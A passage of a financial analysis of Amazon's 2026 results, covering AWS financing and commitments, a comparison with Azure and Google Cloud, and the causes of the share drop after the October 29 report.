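Sceptics have good reason to doubt that the returns would stay as high, though. The higher short-term prices for older Trainium chips are a sign of scarcity, and other companies are also building quickly. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in its latest quarter, according to D'Innocenzio. If all this capacity opens as demand slows, cloud companies will have to compete on price to fill it.

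Amazon's costs should fall too once the shortage ends, since it is now paying unusually high prices for memory. But the price cut for customers would apply to the whole service, while Amazon would save only on equipment it hadn't yet bought. In the example, servers would have to become 28% cheaper to make up for a 10% fall in what customers pay.

Fixed-price contracts would delay the effect of lower prices. If the first customer paid the original price for five years and prices were 20% lower after that, the example data center would make a surplus of $2.5 billion over 30 years instead of $11 billion, assuming costs stayed the same. That would be a very poor return for a 30-year investment.

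Jassy's claim is therefore reasonable for servers whose customers have signed long contracts and can afford to pay, but much less certain for the buildings after those contracts end. The most useful evidence would be the prices customers pay to renew when other providers have plenty of capacity, but most of AWS's AI contracts are too new to provide it.

### How Amazon is financing the gap

Amazon had $68.0 billion of bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, including $15.0 billion sold in November. In the first three months of 2026 it raised another $53.4 billion of long-term debt and repaid none, according to its quarterly filing (Amazon). That brought the total to roughly $121 billion.

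This is a large increase, but Amazon can afford it at its current profits. Interest on $121 billion at an illustrative rate of 5% would be about $6 billion a year, compared with $104 billion of operating income over the twelve months to September. Borrowing another $100 billion at the same rate would add $5 billion a year.

Judging by its cash flows, Amazon's cash rose from $90.1 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion by the end of March, mostly because of the new debt. Over the next six months, Amazon had free cash flow of about minus $41 billion and invested another $45 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic. Without further borrowing or sales of securities, these outflows would have reduced its cash to around $19 billion. Amazon also holds securities it can sell, and bought $23.3 billion of them in the first quarter.

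The debt is only part of what Amazon has promised to pay. The next table shows its main commitments at the end of 2025, taken from *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts. The table excludes the bonds Amazon sold in 2026 and ordinary orders that it can usually cancel.

| Commitment, $ billion | Due in 2026 | Due from 2027 to 2030 | Due later | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
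| Long-term debt, including interest | 5.2 | 29.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 |
| Operating leases | 15.4 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 106.9 |
| Finance leases and similar obligations | 2.4 | 8.1 | 14.0 | 24.5 |
| Leases that had not yet begun | 5.8 | 28.8 | 61.7 | 96.4 |
| Purchases Amazon can't cancel | 19.9 | 29.4 | 35.5 | 84.8 |
| Total | 48.7 | 141.8 | 230.3 | 420.8 |

The leases cover all of Amazon, including warehouses and offices as well as data centers. More than half of the $421 billion falls due after 2030. Much of the rest, such as rent on buildings Amazon already uses, comes out of operating cash flow before Amazon calculates free cash flow. Adding the whole $421 billion to the current cash outflow would therefore exaggerate the problem.

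Amazon had agreed to pay $96.4 billion in rent on leases that hadn't begun, so this rent was not yet a cost in its profits or cash flow. Amazon will still owe it if demand is weak when the buildings open.

When asked in July how Amazon would finance the next few years, chief financial officer Olsavsky mentioned the debt the company had already issued and said it had many options, but he announced no new plans. In October, Jassy told analysts that Amazon could afford the investment.

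Selling Trainium chips outside AWS from late 2027 could bring in some money sooner. On the October call, Jassy described a trade-off between the quick payment from selling a chip and the cash it could earn over several years in Amazon's own cloud. The supply of silicon wafers used to make the chips limits how many Amazon can sell or use itself.

Amazon's other option is to spend less. Cutting its purchases of property and equipment by only 20% over the past twelve months would have brought free cash flow to zero. It could make much of a cut of that size by delaying server orders, but this would leave it with less capacity to sell, and it might fail to supply customers who have already signed contracts.

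Amazon would be in a harder position if AI customers stopped paying. Its operating cash flow and the value of its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would probably fall together, and lenders might charge it more just as it needed to borrow. But even if operating cash flow fell by a quarter from its current level, it would be about $126 billion a year, nearly enough to cover Amazon's capital expenditure in 2025. Amazon could cut capital expenditure below that level if it no longer needed so many new data centers. Its shareholders would own expensive buildings that earned too little, but Amazon could probably still pay its debts.

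## AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud compared

AWS is still the largest of the three big cloud businesses, but it grew the slowest in the third quarter of 2026, with sales up 39.3% from a year earlier. Sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48%, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. Google Cloud's sales rose 103%, according to Xinhua's report on Google's parent company, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

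All three are growing faster than in the third quarter of 2025, when, according to Constellation Research, AWS grew 20%, Azure 40% and Google Cloud 34%.

| July to September | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales in 2025, $ billion | 33.0 | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| Sales in 2026, $ billion | 46.0 | 33.2 | 30.7 |
| Increase, $ billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| Growth in 2026 | 39% | 48% | 103% |
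| Growth in 2025 | 20% | 40% | 34% |

AWS has narrowed its gap with Azure from 20 percentage points to nine, but its gap with Google Cloud has widened from 14 points to 64.

### What each company counts

Amazon reports AWS as a segment, with its own sales and profit. Google Cloud is a segment too, but it covers more than rented computing. Its sales include Workspace, Google's subscription office software, according to 财联社, a Chinese financial news service. They also include AI hardware that Google sells to customers for their own data centers.

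Azure is one product line within a much larger Microsoft segment. For years Microsoft published only a growth rate for "Azure and other cloud services," and in 2025 it began giving annual sales in dollars. The $33.2 billion for the latest quarter is the first quarterly dollar figure for Azure that Microsoft has included in its results, as Bishop reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026).

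Microsoft also narrowed its definition of Azure. Its September *Form 8-K* (2026) removes the cloud version of GitHub (a service for storing and sharing code), other developer services, an AI security assistant and healthcare products. This leaves mostly computing and AI services billed by use.

The change makes little difference to the growth rates. Azure grew 40% in the year to June 2026 on the new definition and 41% on the old one. Growth in the third quarter of 2025 was 40% on both, so the new definition does not explain the rise to 48%.

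Office software matters more to the comparison because Google includes email and document subscriptions in Google Cloud's sales, while Microsoft counts them under Microsoft 365, not Azure. "Microsoft Cloud", which combines Azure with Microsoft's business software subscriptions, is a closer match for Google Cloud. Its sales rose 30% to $63.9 billion, an increase of nearly $15 billion.

Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so its first quarter of fiscal 2027 covers the same months as Amazon's third quarter of 2026, July to September. The companies' annual figures cover different periods. Azure's sales were $101.9 billion in fiscal 2026, from July 2025 to June 2026. AWS sold $148.4 billion over the same twelve months, 46% more. Using AWS's calendar 2025 sales of $128.7 billion instead would understate the gap, at 26%.

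### Does AWS grow more slowly because it is larger?

A common defense of AWS is that a large business can't grow as fast as a small one. Herrera wrote that Amazon's growth rates are lower than its peers' because it pioneered cloud computing. The arithmetic is sound, since an extra $13.0 billion of sales was 39% growth for AWS but would have been 86% for Google Cloud.

Comparing the dollars each business added removes the effect of its starting size. The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft's restated accounts for Azure, and from reported sales and growth rates for AWS and Google Cloud.

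| Sales added over the year, $ billion | To Q3 2025 | To Q3 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AWS | 5.5 | 13.0 |
| Azure | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Google Cloud | 3.8 | 15.6 |

AWS added $2.2 billion more revenue than Azure did, so Azure's growth rate is now higher only because its base is smaller. In 2025, by contrast, Azure added more revenue than AWS despite being about 40% smaller at the start of the year.

AWS's larger size doesn't fully explain why it grew more slowly than Google Cloud, which added $2.6 billion more in sales than AWS from less than half the starting sales. AWS would have grown 47% if it had added as much as Google Cloud. A larger business should also find it easier to add a given amount of sales, because it has more customers who might increase their spending.

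AWS grew 20% when its quarterly sales were $33.0 billion and 39% when they were $46.0 billion, so its size can't have been the main thing holding it back in 2025. Azure is now almost exactly the size AWS was then, and is growing more than twice as fast as AWS was. At least some of that difference is due to much stronger demand for AI in 2026.

If the latest growth rates lasted another year, Google Cloud would sell $62 billion in the third quarter of 2027, almost as much as AWS's $64 billion. If each business instead added the same dollar amount as it did over the past year, AWS would lead by $59 billion to $46 billion.

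### Market share

Research firms that estimate cloud market shares usually count spending on rented computing and software platforms, leave out office software, and include smaller providers such as Oracle and Alibaba. A simpler method is to calculate each company's share of the three companies' combined reported cloud sales.

| Share of the three companies' combined cloud sales | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Share of the sales added |
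|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AWS | 47% | 42% | 33% |
| Azure | 32% | 30% | 27% |
| Google Cloud | 21% | 28% | 40% |

AWS and Azure both lost share to Google Cloud. AWS lost five percentage points in a year when its growth rate nearly doubled, and Azure lost between one and two points.

These shares leave out every other provider, so they are higher than each company's share of the whole market. They also overstate Google Cloud's share because they include its office software and hardware. Removing an illustrative $6 billion for these from Google Cloud's latest quarterly revenue would raise AWS's share from 42% to 44%. That is still below AWS's 47% a year earlier, which would also be higher without Google's office software.

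### Google's chip sales

Some of Google Cloud's growth comes from selling equipment. Google designs its own AI accelerators, called TPUs. Customers could previously only rent them in Google's cloud, but Google now also supplies complete TPU systems, with networking and software, for customers' own data centers. Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*, 2026).

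If a TPU system sold for $100 million or rented for $30 million a year over five years, the sale could add $100 million to revenue in a single quarter, while the rental would add $7.5 million a quarter. The rental would bring in more overall, $150 million, but the sale would raise this year's growth rate far more.

Kurian didn't give an amount. The next table shows how fast the rest of Google Cloud would have grown at different levels of TPU system sales, assuming there were none in the 2025 quarter.

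| TPU system sales in Q3 2026 | Increase in Google Cloud's other sales | Growth in other sales |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | $15.6 billion | 103% |
| $2 billion | $13.6 billion | 89% |
| $4 billion | $11.6 billion | 76% |
| $6 billion | $9.6 billion | 63% |

If TPU systems brought in more than $2.6 billion, AWS added more cloud sales than Google did, which would greatly strengthen the argument that AWS grew more slowly because of its larger base. But TPU system sales probably can't explain the whole difference in growth rates. Those sales would have to be about $9.6 billion, nearly a third of Google Cloud's revenue, for the rest of Google Cloud to have grown only 39%, the same as AWS. Kurian said that Google Cloud Platform, the computing rental business most like AWS, brought in the "vast majority" of revenue, and that growth without TPU system sales was very strong.

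Amazon could get a similar boost when it starts offering Trainium outside AWS. But a company has to keep finding new buyers to maintain that growth, because a customer that has bought a system doesn't pay for it again the next quarter.

### The same AI developers buy from all three

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose contracts make up a large part of AWS's backlog, also spend heavily with its rivals. Herrera reported that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $389.9 billion on computing from several suppliers, including $110 billion from Amazon. Sean's total of $276 billion for the three big clouds implies that about $121 billion will go to Google.

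Anthropic has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). The contract runs from November 2026 to May 2033, so it added nothing to Azure's 48% growth. It averages nearly $7 billion a year and will help Azure from the fourth quarter on.

These commitments don't show how much of Google Cloud's growth came from Anthropic, but Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs of $9.9 billion in the quarter set a rough limit. If half of that went to Google, that spending would account for at most 32% of Google Cloud's increase, and less if Anthropic was already spending heavily there a year earlier. Google has other large customers too, and Kurian said more than 100 significant customers use TPUs, including AI labs and financial companies.

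Azure depends on OpenAI more than AWS or Google Cloud does. The investment bank Stifel estimated that OpenAI provided about half of Azure's growth in fiscal 2026, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*. By that estimate, OpenAI accounted for nearly $15 billion of the $29.3 billion rise in Azure's sales that year. Without it, Azure would have grown about 20% instead of 40%.

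Microsoft doesn't publish OpenAI's spending, but a $15 billion increase is possible given how much of Microsoft's cloud revenue comes from AI developers. Nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud's revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than developers of the most advanced AI models, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026), so those developers provided a little over 10%. Azure brings in about half of Microsoft Cloud's revenue. If all of the developers' spending went through Azure, they provided just over a fifth of Azure's sales, or more than $20 billion.

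Amazon doesn't publish equivalent figures for AWS, so it is impossible to tell which of the three would be growing fastest without the AI developers.

### Capacity, and who gets to use it

Amazon and Microsoft both say they can't meet demand for their cloud services. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer. Growth at AWS and Azure therefore depends largely on how much capacity the companies add and how much of it they give to outside customers.

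Microsoft added about one gigawatt of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, eWeek reported. AWS added about the same amount each quarter in the year to September 2025. Because Azure is smaller than AWS, the same amount of new capacity raises its growth rate more.

The companies also need computing capacity for their own products. Microsoft uses it for Copilot, its AI assistant, and its own models. Google needs it for AI answers in search and the Gemini app, which has a billion users. This capacity earns money elsewhere in the company or helps keep users, but it doesn't add to cloud sales.

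Better use of existing equipment can also speed up growth. Azure beat Microsoft's forecast of 44% to 45% growth, excluding currency changes, even though other companies delivered some of its rented capacity late. Hood said engineers had freed up scarce computing power for Foundry, Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Prices for tokens from high-quality models were also better than Microsoft had expected.

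Microsoft expects Azure to grow by as much as 50% in the fourth quarter. If AWS grows 9% from the third quarter, its year-over-year growth will be about 41%, and the gap between their growth rates will stay at about nine percentage points.

Google also has the advantage of selling its own leading AI model. When a customer uses Gemini, Google earns revenue from both the model and the computing. Amazon has its own models, but much of the demand on Bedrock is for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Kurian also said that customers who build AI agents buy more computing, storage and databases from Google. Jassy describes the same effect at AWS, so it helps explain why both are growing quickly, but not why Google is growing faster.

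### Operating margins

AWS remains slightly more profitable than Google Cloud, but its lead has almost disappeared.

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operating margin, Q3 2025 | 34.6% | 23.7% |
| Operating margin, Q3 2026 | 38.7% | 36.2% |
| Increase in operating income | $6.3 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Operating income per added dollar of sales | 49 cents | 48 cents |

Google Cloud's operating income tripled to $11.1 billion. Almost half of each business's additional revenue became operating income, although AWS's figure is somewhat inflated because severance costs reduced its 2025 profit.

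Google's results give some independent support to Jassy's claim that AI services can become very profitable. Google Cloud's margin rose by more than 12 percentage points in a year when AI drove much of its growth. But Google, like Amazon, has yet to record some of the depreciation on its new equipment, and selling TPU systems brings in profit sooner than renting them out would.

Microsoft doesn't publish an operating margin for Azure. The nearest figure was for its Intelligent Cloud segment, which also included server software and support services. The segment's margin was 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, the same as a year earlier. Azure made up about three-quarters of the segment's sales, but Azure's margin was probably lower than 40.6% because the segment's software licenses cost very little to supply.

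Microsoft has replaced Intelligent Cloud with a segment that also includes Microsoft 365, so even this rough guide is no longer available. It still reports a gross margin for Microsoft Cloud, which accounts for the direct cost of providing the services but not for research, sales or administration. This margin fell from 68% in the second quarter of 2025 to 65% a year later. AWS doesn't publish a gross margin, and its operating margin of 38.7% can't be compared with Microsoft's 65%.

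### Backlogs

All three companies have much more contracted business than a year earlier, but their backlogs cover different things.

| | September 2025, $ billion | September 2026, $ billion | What it covers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 578 | Contracts of more than a year, mostly for AWS |
| Microsoft | about 391 | 677 | All business products, including office software |
| Google Cloud | 155 | roughly 530 | Google Cloud |

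Microsoft's backlog is the largest, but it includes companies' subscriptions to Word, Excel and email, and Microsoft doesn't say how much is for Azure. eWeek reported OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, which equals 37% of Microsoft's backlog. Microsoft announced the commitment in October 2025, and it could explain most of the $286 billion that the backlog has gained since September 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI together may account for 43% of Amazon's backlog, so Amazon and Microsoft have a similar problem of relying on a few customers.

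Microsoft's new business was weaker than its backlog suggests. Its commercial bookings, a measure of newly contracted sales, fell 12% from a year earlier, 格隆汇 reported. The 2025 quarter included a very large Azure order, which makes the fall look worse than it was.

Google Cloud's backlog figure for 2026 is the least certain. *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) puts its orders at 3.7 trillion, apparently in yuan, or about $530 billion at an illustrative seven yuan to the dollar. The backlog was $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. Most of the growth since then had come by March 2026, when the backlog was over $460 billion, according to Capital Brief.

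At the latest quarter's pace of sales, Google Cloud has a backlog of about 4.3 years and AWS has one of 3.1. AWS's backlog is therefore not unusual in an industry where the same AI developers have signed very large contracts with several suppliers.

### Capital expenditure

Amazon spends more than either rival and has less profit to pay for it. Amazon's figure in the table is its purchases before subtracting any sale proceeds or incentives. Microsoft's figure includes about $5.8 billion beyond what it paid in cash, which normally comes from finance leases.

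| July to September 2026 | Amazon | Microsoft | Alphabet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 77.3 | 45.2 | 51.4 |
| As a share of sales | 38% | 49% | 40% |
| Operating income, $ billion | 28.1 | 45.9 | 40.6 |
| Capital expenditure per dollar of operating income | $2.75 | $0.98 | $1.27 |

Amazon's spending is the lowest of the three as a share of sales, but this comparison is misleading because most of Amazon's sales come from stores that earn only a few cents of profit per dollar. Microsoft and Alphabet have very profitable software and advertising businesses to help pay for their data centers.

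Amazon's free cash flow was about minus $33.5 billion in the third quarter alone. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Hood expects Microsoft's to stay positive through fiscal 2027.

For calendar 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Alphabet reportedly $195 billion to $205 billion. Alphabet has raised its plan since April, when Capital Brief reported a range of $180 billion to $190 billion. Microsoft has reportedly lowered its forecast from $175 billion.

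Microsoft's cut to its spending forecast appears to reflect late deliveries rather than weak demand. The company had expected to spend more than $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, and the shortfall was about as large as the cut. Hood blamed other companies for delivering capacity late. 格隆汇 reported that some of that capacity would now arrive in the "second half", presumably the half of Microsoft's fiscal year that begins in January 2027. That would push the spending into 2027 rather than cancel it. Microsoft still expects to spend more than $50 billion in the fourth quarter.

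Jassy criticized neoclouds for their effect on margins, but the delay also shows another disadvantage of renting capacity, which is that a cloud company depends on someone else to finish the data centers on time. Amazon has the same risk with the buildings it leases, but more control over those it builds.

About three-quarters of Microsoft's spending in the quarter went on short-lived assets such as processors and memory, up from roughly two-thirds in the previous quarter. The higher share means more of the spending will reach Microsoft's income statement within a few years. Amazon hasn't published the same split.

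Dividing these totals by cloud sales doesn't show which company invests best. About a quarter of Amazon's new assets are for warehouses, satellites and other things outside AWS, and Microsoft and Alphabet use part of their data centers for their own software, search and AI models.

Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some due after 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Amazon's main commitments were $421 billion at the end of 2025, but that figure is nine months older and leaves out the bonds Amazon has sold since, so the actual gap between the two companies is probably smaller than the difference between these figures.

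## What investors had expected and why the shares fell

Amazon's shares fell about 7% on the evening of October 29, despite the record operating margin and faster growth at AWS. A share price already reflects what investors expect, so it moves when results differ from those expectations. For example, investors might pay $40 for a share because they expect the company to earn $2.00 a share this year. If it earns $1.90, the share price may fall even though earnings grew 27% from $1.50 the year before.

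The usual measure of expectations is the **consensus estimate**, the average of analysts' forecasts before the results. Data companies survey different analysts, so their averages differ slightly. The estimate for Amazon's third-quarter earnings per share was $1.96 according to the Korean news report *아마존, 실적 부진⋯AI 투자 부담에 시간외 주가 7% 급락* (정, 2026), and $1.97 according to FactSet, a financial data company cited in ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026).

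### Results against forecasts

The estimates below for earnings per share, sales and advertising come from 정, and the one for AWS comes from MarketWatch's *Amazon's stock drops* (2026). The estimates for operating income and capital expenditure are approximate because their source, *美股業績丨亞馬遜季績及指引均遜預期 市後股價一度瀉逾11%* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, gives only how far the results exceeded forecasts.

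| Third quarter of 2026 | Result | Consensus estimate | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earnings per share | $1.89 | $1.96 | −3.6% |
| Net sales | $201.94 billion | $202.31 billion | −0.2% |
| AWS sales growth | 39.3% | 38% | +1.3 points |
| Advertising sales | $19.64 billion | $20.82 billion | −5.7% |
| Operating income | $28.1 billion | about $26 billion | over +7% |
| Capital expenditure | $77.3 billion | about $59 billion | over +30% |

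The sales miss was trivial, but the advertising miss is harder to dismiss. Analysts had known since before the summer that Prime Day was moving, and their forecast of about 18% advertising growth was already well below the second quarter's 26%. The roughly $1.5 billion effect that Amazon attributes to temporary factors exceeds the $1.2 billion shortfall, so analysts may have underestimated those factors. Advertising may also have been slowing for other reasons.

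Capital expenditure was the largest surprise. Analysts seem to have assumed that Amazon would spend the rest of its planned $220 billion fairly evenly, at around $60 billion a quarter. Amazon spent about $18 billion more than they expected. Without that extra spending, free cash flow for the quarter would have been about minus $15 billion instead of minus $33.5 billion.

### A profit miss outside the business

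Operating income beat forecasts by about $2 billion, but earnings per share missed them. The difference must come from interest, investment gains and losses, or tax.

The earnings of $1.96 a share that analysts expected would have meant net income of about $21.5 billion, or about $28.2 billion before tax at a 24% rate. That is $2 billion more than the operating income they expected, so they had apparently counted on about $2 billion from investments and interest. At the same tax rate, Amazon's actual net income implies a loss of nearly $1 billion on those items.

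This reconstruction is rough, since the two averages may come from different groups of analysts, who may also have assumed a different tax rate. But it makes the earnings miss poor evidence that the stores or AWS did worse than expected, because together they earned more than expected.

### Guidance for the holiday quarter

Amazon's **guidance**, its published forecast, was slightly disappointing on sales and more disappointing on profit. The sales estimate below is from FactSet, via ABC News, and the operating income estimate is from 信報財經新聞.

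| Fourth quarter of 2026, $ billion | Amazon's range | Midpoint | Consensus estimate | Midpoint compared with estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Net sales | 240 to 247 | 243.5 | 244.2 | −0.3% |
| Operating income | 28.5 to 33.5 | 31.0 | 33.0 | −6% |

Both estimates fall within Amazon's ranges, but operating income would have to come in near the top of its range to match the estimate. The midpoint of that range is 24% above the $25.0 billion in operating income that Amazon reported for the fourth quarter of 2025, but only 13% above that quarter's figure before special charges.

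Amazon often beats its guidance and analysts allow for that, so a midpoint below the consensus is less worrying than it sounds. A year earlier, operating income before special charges beat the midpoint by $3.9 billion. Beating it by the same amount this time would bring operating income to $34.9 billion, comfortably above the consensus.

### The share price from October 28 to late November

Amazon's shares fell 4.3% on October 29, before the company reported its results. Alphabet had published its results the previous evening, with weaker advertising growth than analysts expected and a larger cash outflow than in the spring. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in the same session, their worst day on record, according to AP's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026).

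| Time | Amazon's share price | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 28, close | about $254.60 | |
| October 29, close, before the results | $243.79 | −4.3% |
| October 29, after hours | about $227 | −7% from the close |
| October 30, minutes after the open | about $230 | −5.6% from the previous close |
| October 30, close | about $240.40 | −1.4% from the previous close |
| November 26 | $252.07 | +4.9% from the October 30 close |

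After-hours trading, which follows the main session, has fewer buyers and sellers, so prices can swing widely. Herrera reported an initial fall of 5%, and D'Innocenzio later reported 7%. 信報財經新聞 reported that the shares were down more than 11% at one point before recovering about half of the loss. The 11% figure may include the 4.3% fall during the day, since that and the 7% evening fall add up to about the same amount.

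Amazon's shares recovered most of their after-hours loss the next day. They were down 5.6% eight minutes after trading began, according to the Chinese outlet 每日经济新闻's news flash *亚马逊股价下跌5.6%* (2026), but closed only 1.41% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 1.8% that day, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 2.9%. Microsoft fell 1.6%, Meta 1.5% and Alphabet 1.4%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside*.

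Amazon's shares did slightly better than the market in the first full session after the results. They lost about $14 over the two days, but roughly three-quarters of that drop came before Amazon published the results.

By November 26, Amazon's shares were at $252.07, 1% below their price before Alphabet's report, according to *Amazon Has 59 Buy Ratings and Not a Single Sell* (Jadeja, 2026). They had been at about $258 a week earlier. They were up 9% for the year but 12% below their 52-week high of $287.20.

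### Which surprise mattered most

Earnings missed expectations by seven cents a share, and the stock fell about $17 a share in after-hours trading. A seven-cent shortfall can't justify a fall of that size by itself, so investors must have changed their view of later years.

*AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the shares fell more than 7% within about 40 minutes of the market's close. This was before management's call with analysts, so nothing said on the call could have caused investors' initial worries. The story already included Jassy's growth forecast for AWS, which did not prevent the fall.

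News reports disagreed about why the shares fell, even within one agency. The Associated Press's early story, which ABC News carried, said investors were focusing on "the core business". A later version by D'Innocenzio added worry about the cash Amazon was spending on AI. The free cash flow figure hadn't changed between the two versions, so such explanations are partly guesswork.

Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, put more weight on the business itself and called the quarter's results "mostly weak", MarketWatch reported. By this account, even AWS disappointed, because its 39.3% growth beat the published consensus of 38% but large investors had been hoping for more than 40%. Reaching 40% would have taken only about $0.2 billion more in quarterly sales, so the gap matters mainly as a sign of how high hopes had risen.

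Jeffrey Favuzza, on Jefferies' trading desk, was more positive. He found the fourth-quarter guidance "light" but called the AWS forecast "a bright spot" because cloud companies almost never forecast growth several years ahead. Sales of Trainium chips outside AWS could push growth above 40%.

Investors also had reason to think the advertising miss reflected more than the changed timing of one sale. AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf could bypass the pages where Amazon shows ads, and in September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. Jassy said few customers do much shopping this way yet. If he is right, agents can't explain much of the third quarter's slowdown. Emily Collins of the research firm Forrester called their later effect on advertising "an open question for all of Big Tech".

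The best evidence that spending mattered more comes from Eric Compton, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar. Compton called the results "pretty good overall" and raised forecasts for Amazon's sales and earnings per share, but lowered the estimate of what a share is worth from $300 to $280, mainly because Amazon would need more capital to produce its growth (Compton, 2026, *Amazon Earnings*).

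A company's value can fall even when its profit rises. If a company earns $10 million a year and has to spend $4 million of it on new equipment, $6 million is left for its owners. If profit rises to $11 million but equipment spending rises to $6 million, only $5 million is left. The company is then worth less than before, unless the extra spending leads to enough extra profit later.

Compton cut the estimate by nearly 7%, about as much as the shares fell after hours. Some of the cut may reflect a change of analyst, since Morningstar was transferring coverage of Amazon at the time. Compton also expected the AI investments to pay off, with free cash flow recovering from 2028, and considered the shares cheap at about 20% below the new estimate. By the close on October 30, that discount had shrunk to 14%.

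Amazon kept its spending plan for the year at $220 billion, which is one reason to doubt that the spending caused the fall in the shares. If it sticks to the plan, the extra $18 billion it spent in the third quarter is money that analysts had expected it to spend a few months later, which should hardly change the company's value. The extra spending matters more if investors doubted the plan or took the faster pace as a guide to 2027.

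Investors' reactions to other companies' results fit either explanation. Alphabet fell 12.6% on October 29 after reporting weak advertising and a cash outflow, as Amazon did that evening. Microsoft, which had also just reported, fell only 0.2%, according to prices published with StockStory's *Amazon (NASDAQ:AMZN) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026). It still had positive free cash flow and had spent less than planned, but it also depends much less on advertising.

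According to Kiplinger, Adam Turnquist, a strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, said that AI spending and rising financing costs had been putting pressure on the largest companies' shares for two weeks, and that slower growth in some of their core businesses had made this worse. A link between the worries about spending and core growth is plausible for Amazon, because its stores and advertising help pay for the data centers. The French financial site ABC Bourse's *Wall Street finit en forte baisse après les résultats d'Amazon et Intel* (2026) describes the same fear, that companies will have to finance costly expansion at high interest rates while cash flow from their older businesses weakens.

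Spending was probably the biggest cause of the after-hours fall, since it missed forecasts by far the most and directly caused the cash outflow. Weak advertising and profit guidance made the spending look harder to afford. The evidence that spending mattered most is modest, however. The shares' recovery the next day suggests that many investors soon found the first reaction excessive.

### Analysts' ratings after the fall

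Most analysts kept recommending the shares. On November 3, a Korean report, *월가, 다시 아마존으로 ② 잉여현금흐름 424억달러 적자에도 '매수' 행렬* (김, 2026), gave their price targets as $207 to $405. Price targets are forecasts of the share price, usually a year ahead. By late November, 59 analysts rated Amazon a buy, two a hold and none a sell, Jadeja reported. The average target was $326.51, 30% above the share price.

These ratings are weak evidence that the market was wrong. Brokerage analysts seldom tell clients to sell a large, profitable company, and the wide range of targets shows much more disagreement than the ratings do. 24/7 Wall St., the site that published Jadeja's article, has its own target of $318.20, but its model gives analysts' targets a 60% weight, so it isn't independent of them. Even its pessimistic case, $275.66, was above the current price.

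### Why the shares rose in July

Amazon had already reported negative free cash flow in July, when it also raised its spending plan by $20 billion, but its shares jumped the next day. *Stocks Rise on Big Amazon Earnings Beat* (Venema, 2026) credited the results with lifting the wider market. According to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), Amazon's results and a similar report from Microsoft had eased fears that companies were overspending on AI data centers.

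| | July 30 report | October 29 report |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's sales growth | 20%, helped by Prime Day | 12%, reduced by its move |
| AWS growth | 36.7%, up from 28% | 39.3%, up from 36.7% |
| Free cash flow, twelve months | −$7.6 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Spending plan for 2026 | Raised from $200 billion to $220 billion | Kept at $220 billion |
| Earnings against forecasts | Well above | Below |
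| Amazon's shares the next day | Rose | Fell 1.4% |
| US stock market the next day | Rose | Fell |

Negative free cash flow alone does not explain why the shares fell. In July, investors accepted a small outflow and a bigger budget alongside a sharp acceleration in AWS's growth.

High interest rates can't fully explain why Amazon's shares rose after the July results but fell after the October results. Long-term US government bond yields reached their highest level since 2007 on the day the shares rose in July. In October, the 10-year yield had fallen from more than 5.30% earlier in the month to 4.93%, AP reported. A drop in the shares beforehand might have lowered expectations for one of the reports, but the shares fell before both. They fell 5% on July 23, a week before the July results, according to a headline listed by 每日经济新闻.

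But the comparison can't show that cash was unimportant in October. The outflow was $42.4 billion, against $7.6 billion in July, and investors may tolerate the smaller amount but not the larger. AWS's growth rate had also risen by nearly nine percentage points in July, against less than three in October, and Prime Day had raised sales growth in one report and lowered it in the other. With so many differences between only two reports, we can't isolate any one's effect on the share price. A quarter in which Amazon again spends far more than analysts expect, while advertising and profit meet forecasts, would be a better test.
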